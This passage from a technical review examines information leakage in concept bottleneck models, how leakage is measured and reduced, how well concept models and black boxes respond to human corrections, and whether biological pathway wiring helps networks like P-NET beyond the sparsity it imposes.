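Joint training, in which one loss shapes both the encoder and the predictor, can reward this behaviour. For a concept that is present, the usual concept loss is −ln(score), which is 0.51 for a score of 0.6 and 0.11 for 0.9. Giving crows the lower score therefore adds about 0.2 to the average concept loss. Without the leak, a predictor that had to guess the species would have a task loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so leaking lowers the total when the two losses have equal weight. Giving the concept loss more weight makes the leak smaller but doesn't necessarily stop it, because scores of 0.98 and 0.99 still separate the species if the predictor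 is sensitive enough to use the difference, and they add just 0.005 to the average concept loss.

### What researchers found in 2021

Two papers showed that concept variables in trained models do carry more than their labels say. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays and bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. They trained knee models with a single concept each and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of that concept. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. When the encoder and the grade predictor were trained jointly, errors were only 0.44 to 0.50 whichever concept was used, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten. A variable labelled as a single finding therefore carried most of the information the model needed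 to grade the knee. When the encoder learned its concept without influence from the grading task, errors stayed much closer to the oracle's, at 0.56 to 0.79.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heatmaps to trace the bird concepts to regions of the image. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence is weaker than the knee result because heatmaps can be misleading, and they acknowledge that existing methods may be poorly suited to concept layers.

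Keeping the task out of the encoder's training reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's scores for those two concepts. No image showed either digit, so the predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

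This happens because a concept score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A 9 and a 0 are both "not four", but the 9 looks more like a four, so their scores can differ. The scores therefore preserve some differences between images that the predictor can use. This works even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of four different digits at random, called each division a concept, and again had the predictor judge whether the digit was even. With 100 such concepts, the predictor was right 92% of the time from the encoder's scores and 78% from the yes/no values alone. A network given the pixels reached 99%.

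A useful concept variable is thus poor evidence that the concept itself matters. Even if a model's "increased tremor" score predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremor and Parkinson's may not be strongly related in the data.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested remedies. One artificial task had three independent concepts, and the answer was "yes" when at least two were present. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be right 75% of the time, because the answer is certain when those two agree and there is a 50% chance of guessing it when they don't. A jointly trained model with labels for only two concepts was right more than 90% of the time. Adding an unlabelled unit to hold the third concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the other two. In a separate experiment on digits, forcing the concept variables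 to be uncorrelated also failed, since uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect the leak in the crow and raven model, so researchers have proposed measures based on mutual information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

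CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true concept and ĉᵢ is the model's variable. In the worked example, this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. Interconcept leakage makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. If black wings and a hooked beak occur independently in the data but their scores rise and fall together, each variable contains information about the other.

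Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what the model's variables reveal about the answer beyond the whole list of true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate this with two classifiers, one given the true concepts and one given both the true concepts and the model's variables. The worked example again scores 1 bit, but the two approaches can disagree. Suppose the "black wings" variable also reveals beak shape, which is another concept on the list. Parisini and colleagues' scores can count this as leakage, because the variable carries information beyond its label. Makonnen and colleagues' measure doesn't count it, because the true beak shape is already among the concepts. The pairwise and per-concept scores are therefore better for checking a label, and the conditional measure is better for finding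 out whether the model uses anything that isn't on the list.

Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, changing only the weight on the concept loss. Both models got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced all the concept variables with their true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, although their original accuracy did not. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

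Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage:

- *Weak concept supervision.* More weight on the concept loss reduces leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero, and too much can make training fail.
- *Variables with too much room.* A yes/no concept needs one bit. An unbounded score or a list of numbers can hold far more.
- *An incomplete concept list.* Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
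- *A predictor that is too simple.* When the answer depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way, a linear predictor led to more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause is a problem for designers, who often choose a linear predictor because people can read it. If the task is too complicated for a weighted sum, training can move the complexity into the concept variables, which makes the terms of an otherwise readable formula harder to interpret.

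Makonnen and colleagues likewise found less leakage when the concept loss had more weight. Their leakage estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, perhaps because a shorter list leaves more out. All their data were simulated, and a few estimates came out negative, although true leakage can't be negative.

More concept supervision helps less in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers called an embedding. Parisini and colleagues found that it removed extra information from the concept's probability but increased the information about other concepts in the embeddings. The predictor uses the embeddings, so checking only the probabilities would miss this information.

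A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Training a variable to hold only its concept

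Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective lets variables carry information beyond their labelled concepts. The concept loss requires each variable to contain its concept, but nothing in the objective requires it to exclude other information. In principle, a variable could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective, as long as the concept could be read from it.

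Their remedy is a third term in the loss. For yes/no concepts, and leaving out a constant factor, the total becomes

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the encoder's output for concept j, and tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weights β and γ set the strength of the last two terms. In the worked example, the new term pulls crows and ravens towards the same value, 3, because both have black wings. Training also adds random noise to each variable, with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder that tried to hide the species in outputs of 2.99 and 3.00 would fail, because the noise would drown out the difference.

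To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with one trained using the strongest version of the new term.

| Dataset | Unlisted information, ordinary | Unlisted information, new term | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, new term |
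|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the listed concepts carried little information about the answer, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage of unlisted information. Adding the new term removed the leakage, which also eliminated most of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the term barely reduced the unlisted information, so the method does not fully prevent leakage on realistic images.

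Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy should not count against their models, because it shows that predictions rely less on unlisted information. That is reasonable if the aim is accurate labels, but few people would use a model that is right a quarter of the time when another is almost always right.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can know in advance which concepts every future task will need. Generating the lists with language models doesn't solve the problem, since concept models built on them still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. An accurate concept model therefore has to let some information from outside its list reach the predictor.

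Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Imagine splitting each concept's representation into a part that changes when someone corrects the concept and a residual part that stays the same. *Sufficiency* means that the residuals, R, hold the useful information in the image x that the concepts miss:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).

*Localisation* means that the part a correction changes contains what the concept itself contributes to the answer. The crow and raven model fails the sufficiency condition because its only information about the species is in the number that the birdwatcher overwrites. If it had one number for black wings and another for the remaining differences between species, it could meet both conditions.

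To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, calculated after replacing every concept with its true value. In the worked example, this sets "black wings" to 1 for all birds, so a model that had encoded the species in that value would lose the information it needs to predict the species. The model can lower this loss only by storing that information somewhere the replacement doesn't erase it.

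The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 extra unlabelled units and the new loss. The comparison model had neither, and its predictor learned from the true concept values, which keeps leakage low. The leaky model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for the comparison model. The leaky model also recognised the concepts almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939, and became more accurate when given true concept values.

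Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to identify a species. On average, the leaky model trained with the new loss shared 4.31 of the five with the low-leakage model. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, which is not significantly more, while a leaky model trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage one. By the usual measures, then, the leaky model with the new loss used its concepts much as the low-leakage model did. Espinosa Zarlenga uses these results to argue that most such complaints about leakage are unfalsifiable.

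These results disprove the strong claim that leakage always stops people from correcting a model. They don't show that labels stay accurate when the variables they name leak. In the main experiment, the model could store the extra information in 500 unnamed units, and the paper did not measure how much of it was in the 22 named ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a side channel than for variables that mean more than their names. The two sides disagree more about the word "leakage" than about what to build. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar design for future work, with an extra variable for what the concepts miss, so that the named variables can represent only their concepts.

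Correcting concept values still lowers accuracy when a model stores the concept and the leaked information in one number. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the tests on animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes. With the new loss, models that had no separate place for the leaked information started out more accurate than the low-leakage model but lost accuracy as they received correct concept values.

The comparison of weights is also incomplete, because five large weights can match while hundreds of small ones together matter just as much. For example, 500 weights of 0.02 add up to the same total as five weights of 2. The leaky model's advantage of 26 percentage points suggests that unnamed information decides the answer for about a quarter of the birds. A doctor or birdwatcher who saw only the top five concepts would not know which cases those were. Reporting how much of each prediction comes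 from unnamed information would help, and Madsen and colleagues' coverage condition requires it.

We can test whether a model's "black wings" score carries information beyond its label by checking whether two birds with equally black wings get different scores, and whether the difference predicts the species. Parisini and colleagues' metrics quantify this.

Improving a model's answer by correcting a concept may not show that the concept's label is right. Concept embedding models are trained with corrected concepts. On the bird data and one of the four other datasets tested, the embedding for a concept's true state came to carry more information about the answer than the embedding for its false state. Correcting a concept selects the more informative embedding, so the answer can improve partly because that embedding helps identify the species.

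### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Much of this debate relies on one set of bird photographs, and the results are harder to interpret because Koh and colleagues assigned concept labels by majority vote across each species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these species-wide labels agree with the original labels for individual images only about 82% of the time, and only 84% of the time where the annotators were certain. Yet concept models match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time, so they must often report what is typical of the species rather than what is visible in the photograph.

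Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the species from the true per-image concepts. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while the accuracy reported for concept models is commonly above 70%. This is a large gap to explain, even though 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because a single online worker labelled each image and made mistakes, and a photograph can show shades of colour that a yes/no label leaves out.

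Part of a concept model's accuracy can come from information that is not in its visible concept scores. A concept embedding model trained on per-image labels identified 67.5% of birds, while a simple classifier given only that model's concept scores identified 52.2%, so the embeddings contained information that the scores lacked. For an ordinary concept bottleneck, the difference was only about 1 point, so almost all the information it used was in its scores.

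The scores can also reflect the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each score could use, then tested how well a classifier could identify the species from the scores. Species accuracy was 72% when each score could use the whole image and 43% when it could use only a 33-by-33-pixel patch. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96% to 90%. Most of the information about species therefore seems to have come from outside the patch, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

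Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would fix the crow and raven model, but for the concept embedding model trained on species labels, it only lowered the accuracy of the scores-only classifier from 69.7% to 69.5%. Each species has its own pattern of 112 yes/no labels, so if the encoder reproduces that pattern, the rounded scores are enough to identify the species.

Tests that blur part of the photograph support Margeloiu and colleagues' suspicion without relying on heatmaps. Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered the concept embedding model's score for that concept by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

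Restricting each concept's score to a small patch did not ensure that the patch showed the part the concept named. In models trained on species labels, scores for wing, body and tail concepts often depended on the head, which is the easiest part to identify a species from. The highest-scoring patch was near the correct place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Per-image labels lowered the figure for head concepts to 59% and raised the figure for body concepts to 46%, but the models still rarely located tails and legs.

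Better labels can correct a fault that a stricter loss cannot. Almudévar and colleagues' extra loss term pulls each variable towards the value given by its label, so if the label says that every crow has black wings, the term rewards the encoder for outputting the label's value, 3, even when the photograph shows only the crow's head.

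## Given the same task, which model responds better to human correction?

A doctor who sees that a model has missed an enlarged heart can correct that concept and see how the diagnosis changes. If the concept variable matches its label and the model uses it sensibly, the right value should usually improve the prediction. Correction is therefore a way to test a model as well as to use it. A concept bottleneck has an obvious place to enter the new value, whereas researchers have to create one in an ordinary network.

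### Why a surrogate is not enough

People can't correct a black box by editing a surrogate, the kind of imitation model Rudin criticises, because deleting a bad rule from the surrogate leaves the black box unchanged.

A surrogate may not describe the black box better than an independent model does. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, used tabular data on subjects such as income, credit risk and rearrest. On four datasets, they compared surrogate rules, which imitated a black box, with rules learned from the data without access to the black box. The independent rules agreed with the black box slightly more often on all four. On the income data, they agreed in 95.7% of cases, against 94.2% for the surrogate, and were also more accurate (84% against 76%).

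The comparison favoured the direct rules because they were learned from 80% of each dataset, while the surrogate's rules were learned from only a quarter of those examples. In a second test, of models that give each feature a weight, the paper's table shows that the directly learned model won on all but two datasets, although the text reports that it won on every one. Still, the results give little reason to prefer a surrogate on data like these, and a person who edits a directly learned rule changes the model's actual predictions.

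### Editing a black box through a probe

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for applying corrections to a black box, and uses it to compare black boxes directly with concept bottlenecks. The method needs only a trained network and a small set of examples with concept labels.

They first train a probe q to read the concepts from the network's representation h. When a person changes the concept values to c′, the method looks for the representation h′ that is closest to h and satisfies

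q(h′) = c′.

The network's later layers, g, then compute a new prediction, g(h′). *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) had already proposed changing a network's behaviour through probes.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a probe scores "enlarged heart" as h₁ + h₂, with 0 for absent and 2 for present. For one X-ray, h is (0.5, 0.3), so the score is 0.8. A radiologist says the heart is enlarged. The closest representation with a score of 2 is (1.1, 0.9), which adds 0.6 to each number. If the later layers compute the diagnosis score as 3h₁ − h₂, this change raises it from 1.2 to 2.4. If they compute it as h₁ − h₂, it stays at 0.2.

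The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but the correction has an effect only in the first. Choosing the closest representation preserves as much other information as possible, but a real X-ray might not produce that representation, so the later layers may respond to it oddly.

### Measuring the response and training for it

Laguna and colleagues call the benefit of correction *intervenability*. It is the average drop in prediction loss when someone corrects the concepts:

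intervenability = average of [L(g(h), y) − L(g(h′), y)],

where L measures how far a prediction is from the right answer y. Suppose a correction raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.6 to 0.8. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so this case contributes 0.29. A negative result means that the correction made the prediction worse.

The measure depends on which concepts people correct and on how good the model was to begin with, since a nearly perfect model has little left to gain. A fair comparison therefore also needs each model's accuracy before and after correction.

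Fine-tuning for intervenability uses the same formula as a training objective. The network makes predictions from corrected representations, and training adjusts its later layers to make those predictions more accurate. The encoder and the probe stay fixed. In the example, training might change h₁ − h₂ to 2h₁ − h₂, so the radiologist's correction would raise the score by 0.6 instead of having no effect.

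### Results by setting

The results depended on whether the concepts contained all the information the task needed. On synthetic data where they did, the concept bottleneck recognised them with an AUROC of 0.837, against 0.716 for a probe on the black box. It also gained more from correction than the black box that had not been fine-tuned. When the concept list was incomplete, the black box did better because it could use information that the list left out.

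On chest X-rays from MIMIC, the black box responded to correction only after Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned it. It then outperformed the concept bottleneck, but it was already ahead before any correction, with an AUROC of 0.808 for the diagnosis against 0.765, so its lead did not come only from responding better.

Post-hoc concept bottlenecks gained little from correction or got worse. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports a similar decline for a post-hoc bottleneck on the bird photographs and suggests that correction can harm a model that has not learned its concepts faithfully.

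The X-ray result compares a black box trained on corrections with a concept bottleneck whose standard joint training includes none. It shows that a black box can learn to respond to correction, but not that it would still respond better if both models were trained on corrections.

### Is the winner still post-hoc?

The fine-tuned network does not fit the usual meaning of post-hoc explanation, because fine-tuning changes the model. Its predictions can differ from the original's even when nobody corrects anything, so a hospital that had tested the original would have to test the new version too. The purely post-hoc version, with a probe and no fine-tuning, was the one that failed on X-rays.

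This method also differs from the usual built-in model, because its encoder learned without concepts and its later layers still receive the whole representation, so the prediction doesn't have to pass through named concepts. It needs concept labels only for a small validation set, while a concept bottleneck normally needs them throughout its training data. Laguna and colleagues found that the method still worked when a vision-language model supplied the labels.

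Fine-tuning left the representation unchanged, yet the model went from not responding to correction to responding better than the concept bottleneck model. How well a model responds to correction therefore depends heavily on the layers that use the representation, and isn't enough by itself to show whether the encoder's representation is interpretable.

*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) also adds knowledge late, by attaching a concept layer to frozen medical encoders and fine-tuning only the final classifier. On a set of chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%. For ultrasound images of ovarian masses, it stayed at 85% on one test set and rose from 74.0% to 75.3% on another.

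These small gains are weak evidence of how the model responds to human correction, because an algorithm chose the edits. It tried setting influential concepts to "present" or "absent" until the model gave the right diagnosis, then used the edited values as training examples. An edit can lead to the right diagnosis and still contradict the image.

### Giving built-in models the same training

Later studies trained concept models to respond to correction, and this made a large difference to them too. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A concept bottleneck limited to yes/no values identified 47.9% of birds, while a black box identified 64.8%. The researchers added a side channel of unlabelled variables to recover the missing information.

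So that this side channel does not undo a correction, the model learns how the concepts and the unlabelled variables vary together. When someone corrects a concept, the model updates the unlabelled variables as well. With one of each, the update is

new r = old r + (covariance / variance of c) × (corrected c − old c).

If a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with an unlabelled variable, correcting the concept from −1 to 2 moves that variable from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3. The model was also trained to predict well after someone had corrected every concept.

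The resulting model identified 68.2% of birds before correction and more than 90% after full correction. The extra training mattered most when the side channel was large. Without it, correcting concepts in a model with 500 unlabelled variables left accuracy almost unchanged, but with it the model responded about as well as a model with 20 such variables.

An existing concept bottleneck can also gain some of this ability without full retraining. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds a small module to the unchanged original network. The module learns how concepts vary together, so correcting one updates related ones. The resulting model performs much better than an ordinary concept bottleneck when people correct its concepts.

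These results suggest that Laguna and colleagues' X-ray finding reflects the benefit of training on corrections more than an advantage of black-box models. No one has yet settled which design responds better when both are trained on corrections.

The bird results also overstate what a person could achieve by looking at a photograph, because the labels are assigned by species and so reveal much of the answer. Marcou and colleagues report that a simple classifier identifies 84.9% of birds from the 22 true labels and every bird from all 112.

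A shuffled control can show whether the gains depend on which concepts people correct. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that raising the values of the concepts labelled as present increased bird accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. Shuffling the links between labels and concept variables, with the same number of edits per image, reduced accuracy to 53.54%. The gain therefore depended on editing the right variables, though this doesn't show that those variables held only their named concepts.

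### Correcting only some concepts

Most experiments report results after someone has corrected every concept, but a busy doctor may correct only one or two. Suppose a knee model adds "bone spurs" and "joint narrowing" to get a severity score. Their true values are 1 and 0, but the model estimates 0 and 1, which still gives the correct score of 1. Correcting only "bone spurs" raises the score to 2, which is wrong.

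Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correction does harm. They defined harm as the loss after correction minus the loss before, which is intervenability with the sign reversed. They chose 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, trained concept models with side channels on each set, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

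| Training | Change in loss after full correction | Largest average rise in loss on the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Also penalised for harmful steps | not stated here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either kind of training, correcting every concept raised the average loss by 0.0198. Training for full correction removed that harm, but predictions still usually got worse at some stage of the correction (first row). Adding a penalty for each harmful step made these stages rarer and much milder. Accuracy before correction stayed at about 78% throughout. The average rises in loss were small, but a correction could still seriously worsen the prediction for an individual image.

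Verghese and colleagues also proved that the two conditions proposed for benign leakage don't guarantee that correction helps. Correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The conditions describe where a model stores information, but not what the predictor outputs for combinations of values that were rare in training.

### Missing concepts and imperfect experts

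*Measuring What Matters* tests correction on pictures of fictional robots, which a known rule divides into two types. An ordinary network, which received no corrections, was right 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck with all the relevant concepts started at 84.5% and reached 92.0% after full correction. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised its accuracy to 91.8%.

The advantage disappeared when the concept list came from a sample with only six of the ten types of robot foot. The list named each of the six separately, so for a robot with any other foot, the correct value for every foot concept was "absent", and the model had no information about whether the foot was flat or pointed. Even after full correction, the bottleneck was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others, and its overall accuracy stayed about 2 points below the ordinary network's.

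People also make mistakes when they correct a model. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, the bottleneck with the full concept list reached 88.6% after at most one correction per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert reviewed every concept. Corrections from a language model that was also right about 80% of the time produced only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. The language model's answers were guesses on whether robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. A corrector's overall accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong.

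Mistaken prior knowledge can cause a similar problem. The researchers barred the predictor from giving "has knees" a negative weight, although the true weight was negative. This made the model more accurate before correction, because its encoder could not recognise knees. But it also reduced the benefit of correction from about 8 points to between 1 and 2.

Corrections reduced accuracy most when software had chosen or labelled the concepts. With labels from CLIP, full correction lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, even though every yes/no answer stayed the same. The predictor had been relying on extra information that had leaked into the exact scores, and any correction erased it.

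### Concepts taken from the black box

Some recent hybrids take their concepts from a trained network rather than from a list written by people. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a black box's representation to find features. A multimodal language model names the features and labels images with them, and a new concept bottleneck model learns from those labels. People can correct the new model, but their corrections don't reach the original black box. The labels also come from software, so the robot results are a reason to test whether correcting them helps.

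*Concepts from Representations* keeps the original encoder and rebuilds its representation from named concepts, discarding whatever they cannot reproduce. Across 11 image datasets, the method averaged 86.97% accuracy, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full representation. The concepts therefore preserve most of the useful information, but random projections can do that too, so the result is weak evidence that correcting a named concept would have the intended effect.

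*Intervening in Black Box* (2025) aims to change the black box itself. When the network misclassifies an image, the method uses named concepts to find a visual concept behind the mistake, then deletes or replaces it. In one example, descriptions of a flower's spathe and spadix pointed to a misleading concept about its pistil. Examples like this show that people can correct a black box through concepts, but a single repaired image doesn't show whether the same edit worsens predictions on other images.

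Features found in a black box may also be hard to control. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 65,536 features from CLIP's image encoder and scored how well each one matched a name. They then increased each feature's value while a vision-language model described a blank white image, and checked whether the description moved towards that feature's name.

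Only 19% of features scored above average on both interpretability and steering. Features that matched their names well were only slightly more likely to be easy to steer with (49%, compared with 41% of the rest). The dictionary lacked 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to its training images. Kulkarni and colleagues removed the least useful features and trained new ones for concepts users chose, which raised the average interpretability score by 32.1% and the steering score by 14.5%.

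## In biology, does the knowledge matter or only the sparsity it imposes?

P-NET and similar networks might be accurate because they have few connections rather than because biological pathways determine which ones they keep. Researchers can test this by comparing each network with a randomised control, which has the same number of connections chosen at random.

### Shuffling the pathways

*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) ran this control on published models. It reviews 20 models and at one point implies that all 20 were evaluated, but it reports results for 15. Of the other five, two had no code available and three lacked the data needed to run them.

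The randomised version of a model keeps each pathway's size but replaces its genes. If the database assigns three genes to "DNA repair", the unit with that name instead receives three genes drawn at random. Caranzano and colleagues trained both versions of each model 20 times, each time on a different 80% of the data, and tested them on the rest. They took the settings from each model's published code or tuned them using the real pathways, so any bias from the settings should favour the real pathways.

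None of the 15 models did significantly better with real pathways than with random ones, and three did significantly worse. The table lists those three first, then three that showed no significant difference. R² is the share of variation a model explains. The C-index is the chance that a model puts two patients in the right order of survival, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
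|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| P-NET | Type of prostate tumour | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| CoxPASNet | Survival | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUROC | 0.600 | 0.608 |

The three wins for random pathways are small, and MPVNN's average combines very different results across cancers. Shuffling raised its C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer. These results support the claim that real pathways give no consistent advantage more strongly than the claim that random ones are better.

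Some of the ties are also weak evidence. PASNet barely beats guessing, and its AUROC varied by about 0.067 between runs, so a small benefit from real pathways would be hard to detect. CoxPASNet is more informative, because its score varied by only 0.002 between runs and was the same with either kind of pathway. Caranzano and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 30 different shuffles on five of the models, to check that the result did not depend on the particular shuffle they had used. In another test, they removed the most predictive genes in stages, in case a few strong signals were hiding the value of the pathways. The real and random versions still performed about equally well.

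The paper's main comparison doesn't fully support its title, because both versions of each model are equally sparse and comparing them can't show that sparsity helps. To examine that, Caranzano and colleagues varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99% in five models. Real pathways usually leave out 97% to 99%. Two models, BINN and DeepKEGG, did significantly better at a different level of sparsity than the one the pathways imposed. However, the levels were compared on the test data, where the best of several options will look good partly by luck. Caranzano and colleagues recommend tuning sparsity on separate validation data.

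Their shuffle also changes how many pathways each gene belongs to, though it preserves the number of genes in each pathway. In PASNet's database, a gene belongs to 6.5 pathways on average but the median is 4, because a few genes belong to very many. The shuffle spreads these connections more evenly, which could help the random version by giving genes with few pathways more influence. A stricter control would preserve both counts, and would show whether the real groupings are uninformative or whether the database's bias towards well-studied genes cancels out their benefit.

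### What a ranking of genes can show

Caranzano and colleagues also argue that real pathways bring no clear advantage in interpretability. They looked up the 100 most important inputs to each version of DeepKEGG in a database of disease genes, and found known links to tumours for 21 inputs in the version with real pathways and 20 in the random version. For PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes stood out in both versions. The rank correlation between the two versions' orderings of the inputs was 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

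The counts of 21 and 20 are hard to interpret unless we know how many tumour genes a random selection of 100 inputs would contain, and two lists can have similar counts while sharing few genes. A correlation of 0.4 would be low if two training runs of the same pathway model correlated at 0.9, but high if they correlated no better than 0.4.

A more basic limitation is that all four tests rank input genes. Any network that predicts recurrence well must use genes related to recurrence, with or without pathways. People build pathways into a network to learn about its hidden units, for example whether the unit called "DNA repair" tracks DNA repair. A shuffled network can't be used to test this, because its "DNA repair" unit receives arbitrary genes. Caranzano and colleagues left PathCNN out of the interpretability tests because its explanations rank whole pathways, and a ranking of random pathways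 would be meaningless.

Their results therefore undermine two common arguments that pathway labels are right, though they don't show that the labels are wrong. One argument is that the model predicts well, but models whose units have random inputs also predict well. The other is that the model rediscovers known disease genes. Wysocka and colleagues had already observed that researchers often present the recovery of known relationships as evidence that a model is biologically plausible. If a shuffled network recovers about as many, recovering them is weak evidence about the pathways.

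### Where the real wiring did better

Real knowledge has done better in other controls. Selby and colleagues cite a study by Pedersen and colleagues in which randomised sparse networks of similar size did worse than the biological version. They also complain that many studies don't include an uninformed network for comparison, so it is hard to say how typical that result is.

Rankings of different models can't show what the pathways contributed, because the models differ in too many ways. *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* (2026) associates pathway knowledge with high accuracy and stability, and places DeepKEGG among its top two methods. Yet DeepKEGG is one of the three models that did better with random pathways. P-NET also uses pathways but did poorly in the same benchmark, which attributes this to an architecture so sparse that pathways can't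 exchange information.

Fortelny and Bock (2020) make the most detailed case for real biological wiring in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*. When a cell passes on a signal, a receptor on its surface activates signalling proteins, which activate transcription factors, which change gene activity. Their network runs this chain backwards, from the gene activity measured in a single cell, through units named after transcription factors and signalling proteins, to a prediction of whether the receptor was stimulated. Every connection comes from a database of known regulatory relationships.

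On T cells, the network's median AUROC was 0.984. Ordinary networks with the same number of units scored between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best one had 151 times as many connections. Fortelny and Bock also shuffled the connections while preserving the network's overall structure. The shuffled networks generally predicted less well, so the knowledge contributed something beyond sparsity.

It isn't clear why this result differs from Caranzano and colleagues'. Sample size is unlikely to be the whole reason. Single-cell experiments usually provide more examples than patient studies, but PathDNN had almost 199,000 samples and still did slightly better with random pathways. The kind of knowledge may matter more. A pathway database mostly lists which genes belong together, whereas Fortelny and Bock used directed links between specific proteins and built the network around the receptor they were studying.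 Their shuffling experiment also covered only one dataset.

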